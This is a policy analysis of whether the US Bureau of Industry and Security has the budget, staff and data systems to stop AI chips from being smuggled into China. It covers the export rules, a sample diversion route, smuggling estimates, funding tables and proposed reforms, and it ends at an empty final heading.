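# Is the US Bureau of Industry and Security too under-resourced to enforce AI chip export controls?

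## What does BIS have to do to keep AI chips from reaching China?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and licenses exports of those goods. Since October 2022 the controls have covered AI chips, the advanced processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The chip controls are mainly meant to keep the most powerful processors out of China, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded them. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, the Institute for Progress and other think tanks argue that BIS has too little money, too few people and outdated technology for the job. The rival explanations for weak enforcement are political direction, management and gaps in the rules.

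BIS writes the export rules, decides applications for export licenses, and investigates people who break the rules. An export license is BIS's permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that nobody may send controlled items to without a license. A unit called Export Administration handles licensing, and a separate enforcement unit employs the agents who investigate violations. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described both units to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). To bring a case, the agents need engineers from the licensing side to determine that the item was controlled and that the exporter needed a license for it.

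AI chip controls share BIS's budget with several other duties. Export Administration also runs the investigations behind tariffs under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a law on imports that threaten national security. Kessler told the committee that BIS had launched more than a dozen of these investigations, and that the president had imposed tariffs on goods including steel, semiconductors and lumber. Another BIS office regulates foreign technology in American supply chains. It works mostly on a rule that bars software from foreign adversaries in US passenger vehicles from model year 2027, and connected hardware from model year 2030. Licensing officers and agents also have to enforce the export restrictions on Russia, which Washington greatly widened after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

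### What the chip controls cover

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued the first AI chip controls, which restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment, and goods for supercomputers. The US government also warned that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments block end-use checks, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. In an end-use check, US officials visit a site to confirm that an exported item is at the location and with the user listed in the paperwork.

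A year later BIS tightened the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 17, 2023, exporters have also needed a license to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if its own offices are elsewhere. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The rule makes checking harder because a Singapore address is no longer enough to show that a sale is allowed, and somebody has to find out who owns the buyer.

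The United States then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a powerful chip, though a generation behind Nvidia's newest. BIS put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS previously reviewed license applications with a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200's TPP is just under 16,000.

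These sales carry many conditions, each of which must be verified. The applicant must certify that the sales will not make any American customer wait longer for chips, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese customer must screen anyone it gives remote access, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. BIS committed to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications.

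BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, but one application can cover many chips. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approvals for more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). BIS gave those approvals within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), and some went to companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. The committee also alleges that Nvidia proposed to sell through intermediaries that may be fronts for smugglers. If so, licensing officers have to vet the intermediaries as well as the customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*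 also lists "enforcement challenges" among the drawbacks of the H200 policy.

The licensed trade has since stalled. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on October 25. Kress gave no reason, but the obstacle seems to lie more with Beijing than with Washington. The Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes about 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. There is no sign that Washington has withdrawn the licenses. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips already count as exported to China, but BIS still has an interest in where they go next, and monitoring a stockpile of that size is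 a job in itself.

Two days after Kress spoke, BIS introduced the largest change since 2023, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which partly concerns cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent time on them in, say, Malaysia. Now an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

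"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centers that share work as a single system count together, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. Checking compliance requires information that port inspections can't provide: how much computing a foreign data center sells, who ultimately owns its customers, and whether those customers are ranking videos or training a language model.

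The same rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Diversion means moving a legally exported item to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it, and smuggling is the deliberate form. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Licensing officers will therefore receive applications that exporters did not previously have to file, as well as reports to check against claims of American ownership. The Commerce Department has also promised to watch for countries that tolerate evasion.

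The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so BIS did not draft it alone and may not have drafted any of it. BIS is still responsible for licensing and enforcement.

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but BIS never enforced.

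### One shipment, from order to courtroom

Suppose that a dealer in California sells 64 servers, each with eight H200s, to a reseller in Malaysia that intends to pass them on to a company in Shanghai. The firms are invented, but their methods come from three cases that the Justice Department announced in 2025, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Most of the details below about those cases are allegations, though one defendant has pleaded guilty.

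The dealer is the first person who could stop the sale. The reseller is a few months old, has no data center, is vague about what the servers are for, and pays from another company's account. BIS published guidance on such warning signs in May 2025 and expects sellers to act on them. In one real case, against a California company, ALX Solutions, the defendants had set up the firm 20 days after BIS began to require licenses for the chips. BIS doesn't know about the order at this stage unless the dealer reports it.

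The sale has required a license since November 19, 2026, because the destination is Malaysia. Before that date, BIS would not have required one for a buyer with no Chinese parent, so no licensing officer would have seen the deal. An officer reviewing an application can ask who owns the reseller and whether its premises have the power and cooling to run 64 servers. Other agencies also review applications.

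But a dealer who is in on the scheme can choose not to apply for a license. In Operation Gatekeeper, a case involving at least $160 million in chips, the network allegedly relabeled the goods with an invented brand and declared them as "adapters." A dealer could also pass the reseller off as American-owned and claim the exemption. Licensing officers can only judge what people send them, so catching illegal shipments falls to enforcement.

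The next chance to stop the chips comes at the port. The exporter files an electronic declaration, and BIS might notice that the supposed final user is a freight forwarder, a company that ships other people's cargo. That was one of the warning signs in the ALX case. US Customs and Border Protection can hold and open the crates, and Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates smuggling for the Department of Homeland Security, can open its own case. For any of this to happen, someone has to pick out these crates from all the other cargo moving through a large port.

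Once the servers arrive in Malaysia, the work passes to an export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad who carries out end-use checks and works with the host government. The officer visits the address on the paperwork and asks to see the 64 servers. If they are missing, BIS has a lead; ALX failed this kind of check in Singapore. If they are there, the check confirms their location only for that day, and the reseller can still ship them to Shanghai the following week.

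That second journey also needs a US license, since US controls still apply when the chips move from one country to another, but no US customs officer is there to check the shipment as it leaves Malaysia. BIS might instead learn of it from an employee's tip or from the payments, which banks see before BIS does. In the ALX case, about $1 million came from a company in China that the shipping documents did not list as a recipient. In Operation Gatekeeper, a single defendant received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

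A less conspicuous option is for the reseller to keep the servers in Malaysia and rent them to the company in Shanghai. The 512 chips have a combined TPP of about 8.1 million, below the threshold of 12 million, so the new control on remote access would not apply unless the reseller linked them to other data centers.

If the end-use check fails and a BIS agent opens an investigation, the agent can order the dealer to preserve its documents. The agent can also issue subpoenas, ask to interview staff and, in some cases, have computers copied for forensic examination. Engineers from the licensing unit confirm that the servers were controlled items. If the dealer was merely careless, BIS can impose an administrative penalty, a fine that needs no criminal prosecution.

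If the evidence suggests that the dealer knew where the servers were going, the case also goes to the Justice Department. The FBI may join the inquiry, and a federal prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. An individual who is convicted can go to prison. The administrative and criminal cases often run at the same time. When the chip-design software company Cadence settled over illegal exports to a Chinese organization on the Entity List in July 2025, it paid a $95 million administrative penalty and forfeited another $45 million. If the Malaysian reseller is out of a prosecutor's reach, BIS can still add it to the Entity List.

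Enforcement takes time. Morrison Foerster dates the alleged ALX exports from October 2022 to July 2025, and the charges came a month later. Chips exported at the start of that period could have been running in China for nearly three years before the charges.

### How large BIS is now

Congress gave BIS $235.0 million for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). By Kessler's figures, $122 million of that went to the enforcement unit, which leaves about $113 million for licensing, tariff investigations, the supply chain office and everything else. The administration has asked for far more for fiscal 2027. For now, the enforcement unit has 299 positions, some of which may be vacant, and 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. These staff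 cover every kind of good that BIS controls, including AI chips.

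## Why do analysts say BIS lacks the means to stop chip smuggling?

Analysts who make this argument say that smugglers bring AI chips into China in large numbers and make far more money from the trade than BIS can spend on stopping it. They also say that BIS has too few people and outdated computer systems, and that its workload keeps growing. These analysts tend to conclude that large-scale smuggling will continue unless Congress gives BIS more money.

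*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the fullest version of this argument. Tim Fist also directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), which wrote in a March 2025 submission on the federal AI Action Plan that funding and modernizing BIS "should be a top priority of this administration." The two think tanks' views are therefore not entirely independent. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) made a similar case before the 2024 election in *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*.

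The argument has supporters in both parties. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned that BIS risked becoming overwhelmed. Dorsey (2025) of the conservative Heritage Foundation called BIS "critically understaffed" in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. Senate Democrats' staff reached the same view in a Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024).

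BIS's own head, Kessler, agrees. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger." The second phrase is probably emphasis, because the budget request he was defending would somewhat more than double the unit, while a literal reading would mean tens of thousands of people.

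### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Nobody has a count of the AI chips smuggled into China, but Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. To make this estimate, they described two smuggling routes, gave each unknown quantity a range, and had a computer draw values from those ranges many times.

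On the first route, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers outside China, relabel them and ship them on. Grunewald and Fist estimated the number of chips smuggled this way by multiplying the number of sellers by the sales of each. Wall Street Journal reporters had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The lower sales figure matches the average in news reports, about 200 chips a year, and the upper one reflects larger regular orders.

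On the second route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts and buy directly from chip or server makers. The model has one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale, a 20 percent chance that they used both, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong.

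The estimate depends most heavily on how many chips each seller moves, for which there is little evidence. In a rough calculation, taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 75 sellers moving 130 chips a month each, or roughly 118,000 chips a year from the first route alone. If the same 75 sellers moved only 17 a month each, the total would be about 15,000 a year. Grunewald and Fist concede that they modeled how smuggling could succeed and paid less attention to how it could fail, which would tend to push the estimate up. In October 2023 they had given even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

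They did find some separate evidence in 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the model before the H200. Some of the listings were probably fake, as the two acknowledge, but the largest deals are unlikely to appear on a public marketplace.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI computing, gives a newer and higher estimate. It puts the total smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents," with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate isn't directly comparable with the CNAS figure because it covers more than one year and measures computing power, so one newer chip can count as several. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of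 the H100-equivalents. Some of that evidence is allegations, but it depends much less on guesses about undetected smuggling, and it makes the lowest figures in the CNAS range look unlikely.

Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap of more than $3 billion in servers shipped from Malaysia to China is suspicious.

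US prosecutors have brought some large cases. The biggest that Kessler mentioned in July 2026 is an indictment of three people over an alleged "multi-billion dollar scheme" to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. At $50,000 per chip, the price in one order that journalists uncovered in 2024, even $2 billion would buy 40,000 chips. Operation Gatekeeper, a 2025 case, involved at least $160 million. Singapore has a separate case against three people accused of lying about where $390 million worth of servers would end up.

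Nvidia has long said that it does not tolerate diversion. Responding to reports of smuggling in 2024, the company said that it insists its customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions," and that illicit trade would burden its business. One of the clues Grunewald and Fist cited was that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, far more than the local AI industry seemed to need. Nvidia said that customers use Singapore for billing, and that less than 2 percent of its revenue came from chips it shipped there.

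The explanation weakens the Singapore figure as evidence of smuggling. But it doesn't show where the other chips went after Nvidia's customers took delivery, which is when most diversion seems to happen. The servers in the Singapore case went to Malaysia. A manufacturer can follow the rules and still lose track of its products two or three resellers later. Supermicro, Dell and Asus, which make servers, say they comply strictly with export rules, and the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* gives no indication that they knew of the sales it describes. A distributor told the newspaper that the market had "no shortage" of restricted chips.

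### Smugglers' profits and BIS's budget

Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers made about $140 million from just three cases reported by The New York Times and The Information. That is about two and a half times BIS's 2024 enforcement budget of $55 million.

Analysts also compare the profits of the whole smuggling trade with BIS's enforcement budget. News reports suggested that smugglers typically sold chips for 1.3 times the original price, a profit of about $9,000 on a $30,000 chip. If they smuggled 100,000 chips a year, they would make $900 million, more than 16 times the enforcement budget. The profit from one shipment of 800 servers, with eight chips each, would match the budget.

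These figures are before expenses and depend heavily on the markup. The Information described an order of about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. The profit on that order was probably between about $28 million, if the seller charged the typical markup, and $48 million, if the chips cost $30,000 each and the rest of the servers cost nothing.

The comparison is also out of date. Kessler puts the enforcement unit's budget for fiscal 2026 at $122 million. If that covers the same costs as the 2024 figure, profits of $900 million would be about seven times the budget rather than 16 times. Smugglers' profits have probably grown too, if Epoch AI is right about the number of chips.

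A more basic problem is that comparing smugglers' profits with BIS's budget does not show how much more funding BIS needs. Higher profits make smuggling more tempting, but BIS doesn't need to match them dollar for dollar. US law lets BIS fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. At a 30 percent markup, one maximum fine would cancel the profit from six or seven successful deals of the same size. In principle, BIS could make smuggling unprofitable by catching about one deal in eight and collecting the maximum fine.

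Collecting it is much harder. Smugglers can set up a shell company in a few days for a few thousand dollars, while an investigation can take years. BIS also has much less power over a company with no presence in the United States. Grunewald and Fist do not estimate what share of deals BIS catches now, or how many more it would catch with another $10 million. Without those numbers, someone could think BIS is badly outmatched and still not know whether doubling its budget would cut smuggling by 10 percent or 80 percent.

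Smugglers' prices may be better evidence of weak enforcement than their profits. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers in 2024 waited weeks rather than months for them. If smugglers faced a serious risk of losing their shipments, they would presumably charge more.

### Few officers and old computers

BIS carried out 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries. If they had done all the checks themselves, each would have done about 137 a year, or between two and three a week, across all controlled goods, not just chips.

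The true average was lower, because BIS also sends pairs of agents from the United States to countries that no officer covers. BIS officials told the Senate subcommittee's staff that these teams can do 25 to 30 checks in a week but visit a given country only once every two or three years. In about a quarter of all checks, BIS finds a violation or false information, or cannot confirm that everything is in order. At the 2023 rate, that comes to nearly 400 cases a year, each of which may need follow-up.

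BIS has few officers in the regions where chip smuggling is most common. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, a single export control officer handled all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Kessler now counts 25 enforcement officials abroad, which suggests that BIS has expanded since then, although that number may include people other than export control officers. BIS is also short of Mandarin speakers, with reportedly two in-house as of May 2024.

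The clearest example of missed checks concerns Russia and chips more ordinary than AI chips. Exports to Armenia by four large American chipmakers were nearly 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021, and Armenia is a known route for goods bound for Russia. BIS made five Russia-related checks there in fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined, and none in neighboring Georgia, another known route. BIS officials said they would do significantly more checks if they could hire more officers. The Armenian figures support this claim, though the officials have an obvious interest in making it.

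More checks would not catch all smuggling. In the $120 million order, a Malaysian broker rented space in a data center and kept the chips there for a few weeks so that any visiting Nvidia inspectors would see them. The chips then went to China. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also restrict what BIS can investigate inside China, however many officers it has.

BIS's computer systems slow down the staff it does have. Dorsey notes that the main ones date from 2006 and 2008. Senate staff asked for a demonstration in August 2024 and found that licensing officers could search for only one company at a time. Some fields required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company that BIS had recorded as "Incorporated." Because results were often incomplete, several analysts would run overlapping searches, export the results to Excel and combine the spreadsheets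 by hand. Such a system is likely to miss smugglers who work through a series of new shell companies, often with slightly different names and addresses.

The investigators' system had similar faults. It couldn't search the text inside documents, so agents had to open each file. They also had to upload documents one by one and couldn't upload Excel files.

BIS staff had already described most of these problems in 2022 for CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. They estimated that they spent about 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it. If that is roughly right, better software could free up more working hours than a modest round of hiring would add. BIS told GAO in 2025 that it was making incremental improvements as its resources allowed.

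### Has BIS's budget grown or stood still?

The Senate staff, citing a letter from BIS, wrote that the bureau's budget for "core export control functions" had stayed essentially flat since 2010, after inflation. The Foundation for American Innovation makes the same claim. Yet GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024. Separating BIS's different jobs makes the two findings easier to reconcile. The table shows GAO's figures, with the 2013 budgets calculated from the increases GAO reports.

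| | 2013 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | about $94 million | $191 million | +104% |
| Total budget in 2024 dollars | about $125 million | $191 million | +52% |
| All funded positions | 403 | 585 | +45% |
| Supply chain office | 0 | 104 | new |
| Licensing unit | 217 | 218 | almost none |
| Enforcement unit | 171 | 247 | +44% |

Inflation accounts for half of the apparent growth. Much of the rest went to the supply chain office, which received 104 of the 182 new positions and has little to do with export controls. If each of its positions costs the BIS average, the office costs about $34 million a year. Without the office, the 2024 budget was about $157 million, roughly a quarter more than in 2013 after inflation.

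The growth also looks larger because it is measured from fiscal 2013, when Congress took back $8.2 million of BIS's money and left it with an unusually small budget. Adding that money back reduces the growth to about 15 percent over 11 years. That is fairly close to the Senate staff's "essentially flat," given that they started from 2010 and may have defined core functions differently. GAO's doubling is correct for BIS as a whole, but it is a poor measure of the money available for export controls.

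BIS's workload grew faster. GAO's figures show that BIS processed 53 percent more license applications in 2023 than in 2013, and added two and a half times as many names to the Entity List. Matthew Borman, then a senior licensing official, told The New York Times in 2023 that BIS was spending 100 percent of its time on Russia sanctions, another 100 percent on China, and another 100 percent on everything else.

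License applications are a poor measure of how much work smuggling creates, since smugglers rarely apply. But BIS also made 54 percent more of the license determinations that agents need for their cases, while staffing in the licensing unit barely changed. The sale of H200s to China has since added another task because, as Morrison Foerster points out, more licensed trade means more license conditions to monitor.

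The enforcement unit fared better. Its positions grew by 44 percent, its end-use checks by 46 percent, and the number of violations prevented or charged by 32 percent. This growth appears to conflict with Grunewald and Fist's claim that enforcement funding fell in real terms, but they look at a shorter period and at money instead of positions. The unit did about as many checks per position in 2023 as a decade earlier. But those figures include only the checks BIS did, and AI chip smuggling hardly existed in 2013.

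## What funding and other remedies have been proposed, and what has Congress approved?

The Trump administration has asked Congress for two large increases in BIS's budget. Congress granted about 40 percent of the first, for fiscal 2026, and has not yet decided on the second, for fiscal 2027. Legislators and analysts have also proposed cheaper measures that would help BIS's existing staff catch more smugglers, including new data systems, rewards for informants and chips that can report their location.

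### BIS's budget since 2025

| Fiscal year | President's request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | — | — | — | $191 million (White House withheld about $20 million) |
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414.2 million | None yet; stopgap funding until December 11, 2026 |

For fiscal 2025, Congress extended existing funding for the whole year instead of passing ordinary spending bills. That gave BIS $191 million, but the White House withheld about $20 million of it in March 2025.

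Two months later the administration asked for much more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions, including $106 million for 226 new positions, mostly agents and officers abroad. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) noted that most other agencies were facing steep cuts.

The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full amount, a 59 percent increase over the enacted 2025 level, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* recommended only $211 million, a $20 million increase that would have done little more than replace the money the White House had withheld. The final act gave BIS $235 million. Trump signed it on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year.

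The Senate committee has come much closer to the administration's request for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), sent to the full House in May, would give BIS all $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft released on November 12, would give it $414.2 million. That is $179 million more than BIS has now, almost exactly the increase the administration wants for the enforcement unit alone. The senators may have meant to fund the enforcement increase and leave out the rest, but the draft does not divide the money between units.

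The bills also differ in how much of the money BIS could keep without a deadline, which is $180 million in the House bill and $94 million in the Senate draft. The rest would expire on September 30, 2027. To use all the money in the Senate draft, BIS would have to commit about $320 million by then, more than its whole 2026 budget, while recruiting hundreds of people.

None of this money is available yet. In September, Congress passed a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies at their 2026 funding levels until December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Unless BIS received an exception, it is still spending at a rate of $235 million a year. As of December 7, negotiators had not agreed on what should follow the stopgap (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*). Another one on the same terms would again postpone the expansion, which both committees support.

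### What the 2027 request would buy

Most of the increase is for enforcement. The enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669, and the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. The largest item is $151.9 million for 290 agents and the additional officers abroad, according to *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The request also includes 57 positions for finding leads and supporting prosecutions. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) also lists 23 support specialists. These three groups add up to the 370 new positions in Kessler's testimony, so the officers going abroad seem to be among the 290 agents.

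Published summaries disagree about the enforcement unit's total budget. Kessler gave $301 million, up from $122 million, while law firms put it at about $255 million, a figure that appears in Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Kessler's figure fits the rest of the request better. The $179 million increase would cover the $151.9 million item for agents and officers abroad and leave about $27 million for the analysts and other costs. A total of $255 million would mean an increase of only $133 million, too little to cover that item. The lower figure may leave out the analysts or some shared overheads.

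BIS wants $11.7 million for 38 engineers outside the enforcement unit. They would decide whether the goods in a case needed a license and testify in court as technical witnesses, according to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Without them, several hundred new agents could have to wait for the same small group of specialists. Another $19.8 million would pay for 40 analysts to work on Section 232 tariffs, which are unrelated to chip smuggling.

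The $450 million request does much less for ordinary licensing, and the officers who review license applications may get little help even if Congress grants the full amount. Sheppard Mullin found that the request doesn't mention the existing backlog of applications. The administration wrote it in April, seven months before BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

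The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the leaders of both appropriations committees to provide the full $215 million increase (*FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also considered H.R. 4505, a bill to increase the number of export control officers (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Markup of Various Measures 4.22.26*, 2026). Such a law could require BIS to post more officers, but BIS would still need an appropriation to pay them.

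### Would the new agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House appropriations subcommittee in April 2026 that export enforcement agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines ..."

BIS would not receive the money from fines. Federal agencies must pass what they collect to the Treasury unless Congress makes an exception, and the exception for BIS in both 2027 bills covers payments for materials and services but does not mention fines. More fines could reduce the net cost to taxpayers, but BIS could not use the money to hire anyone.

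Recent penalties fall within Lutnick's range, but only because of one case. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, BIS imposed a little over $258 million in civil penalties, by Sheppard Mullin's count. That is nearly four times the enforcement unit's budget for a period of that length, which is about $66 million. But $252 million came from a single settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. The other penalties came to roughly nine cents per dollar of the enforcement budget.

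Penalties also vary widely from year to year. Kessler put the total at $16 million in 2024, less than a third of that year's enforcement budget, and at $324 million in 2025. A few large settlements can determine whether penalties exceed the unit's budget in a given year.

Lutnick's ratio is also hard to apply to new staff. To bring in three times the cost of the $151.9 million item, BIS would have to impose about $456 million in additional penalties every year, well above its total for 2025. Bringing in ten times the cost would require $1.5 billion. BIS has presumably started with some of the most promising cases, so the next 290 agents may bring in less per person than the current ones.

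Applied Materials, the software company Cadence and the German manufacturer Bosch paid the largest fines, and none of their cases was about smuggled AI chips. These companies have assets and reputations to protect, whereas a shell company in Malaysia can close before BIS collects anything. If BIS judged its agents by the fines they brought in, the agents would have good reason to pursue large, established firms and leave the smugglers alone.

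CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending legislation could increase fines further, which would raise the potential penalty for companies that can pay. Larger fines would cost BIS almost nothing, but they work only when agents have a case and US authorities can reach the offender.

### New data systems

CSIS proposed in 2022 that Congress spend $25 million a year for five years on new technology for export control enforcement, because BIS staff lose so much time to old software. The $125 million total is less than the administration now wants to spend in a single year on new agents and officers abroad.

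The main bill is the BIS IT Modernization Act, H.R. 4920, from Representatives Jason Crow, a Democrat, and Tom Kean, a Republican. CyberScoop describes its purpose as helping BIS track sensitive American technologies. In June 2026, Crow proposed adding a version to a larger bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Crow, 2026) would replace BIS's main systems with a single one that manages cases and draws in trade data from outside suppliers. Staff could use it to look for shell companies and suspicious trade routes, and to share information with intelligence agencies and foreign partners.

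Investigators would probably benefit most from being able to connect records. A new reseller in Malaysia may share an address, director or bank account with a company that BIS investigated a year earlier. With linked data, the system could flag the reseller before the servers leave California.

BIS staff roughly estimated in 2022 that they spent 80 percent of their time looking for data. If new software cut that to 60 percent, they would have twice as much time for analysis without any hiring, though this would depend on BIS buying a system that works. Crow's amendment also calls for BIS to reconsider whether it needs more or fewer staff as the new systems arrive.

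The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 4920 by 39 votes to 5 in April 2026, according to LegiList's *BIS IT Modernization Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $99 million through 2031. Congress would still have to appropriate that money. Crow's amendment would authorize $25 million a year for fiscal 2026 through 2029, but that money would come out of BIS's regular appropriation. Unless Congress raised the overall budget, BIS would have to cut other spending.

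BIS already has another source of money for technology, but it is running out. The White House's *Department of Commerce* (2026), a chapter of the president's 2027 budget, lists BIS modernization among the projects of a Commerce Department fund that reuses expired appropriations. The budget tables show about $54 million in commitments across all the fund's projects in fiscal 2026 and only about $1 million in 2027. BIS will therefore probably have to pay for any large new system from its own appropriation.

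### Paying informants and giving investigators more time

Smuggling schemes need people to relabel crates, write false invoices and rent warehouses. Any of them could tell BIS what an agent might take months to find, and a reward would give them a reason to come forward. The Senate Appropriations Committee backed a BIS whistleblower program in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025).

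The committee directed the Commerce Department to report on how a program to pay informants might work, but did not create one. The report was due within 120 days of the 2026 spending bill becoming law, which meant late May 2026 if the instruction survived into the final package. The committee wanted BIS to pay only for original information that led to a successful enforcement action, and to protect informants' identities. Both 2027 bills would let BIS pay informants, but neither sets aside an amount for rewards or specifies how large they should be.

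The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. On those terms, an informant would have earned $9.5 million to $28.5 million for a tip that led to Cadence's $95 million administrative penalty. An informant who exposed a shell company with an empty bank account might get nothing. To attract tips about smugglers, BIS would probably need fixed rewards or a fund that paid informants from other companies' fines. Congress would have to approve such a fund, since the fines now go to the Treasury. BIS would also need staff to sort good tips from bad, and its agents already have more leads than they can follow.

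Another inexpensive measure, H.R. 8202, would give agents longer to finish their cases by extending the time limit for bringing cases over export violations from five years to ten. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44 to 0, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Smugglers could no longer count on an investigation running out of time after five years. But chips would be long obsolete by the time of a conviction nine years after shipment, so the longer limit would do more to deter smugglers than to recover the chips.

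### Chips that show where they are

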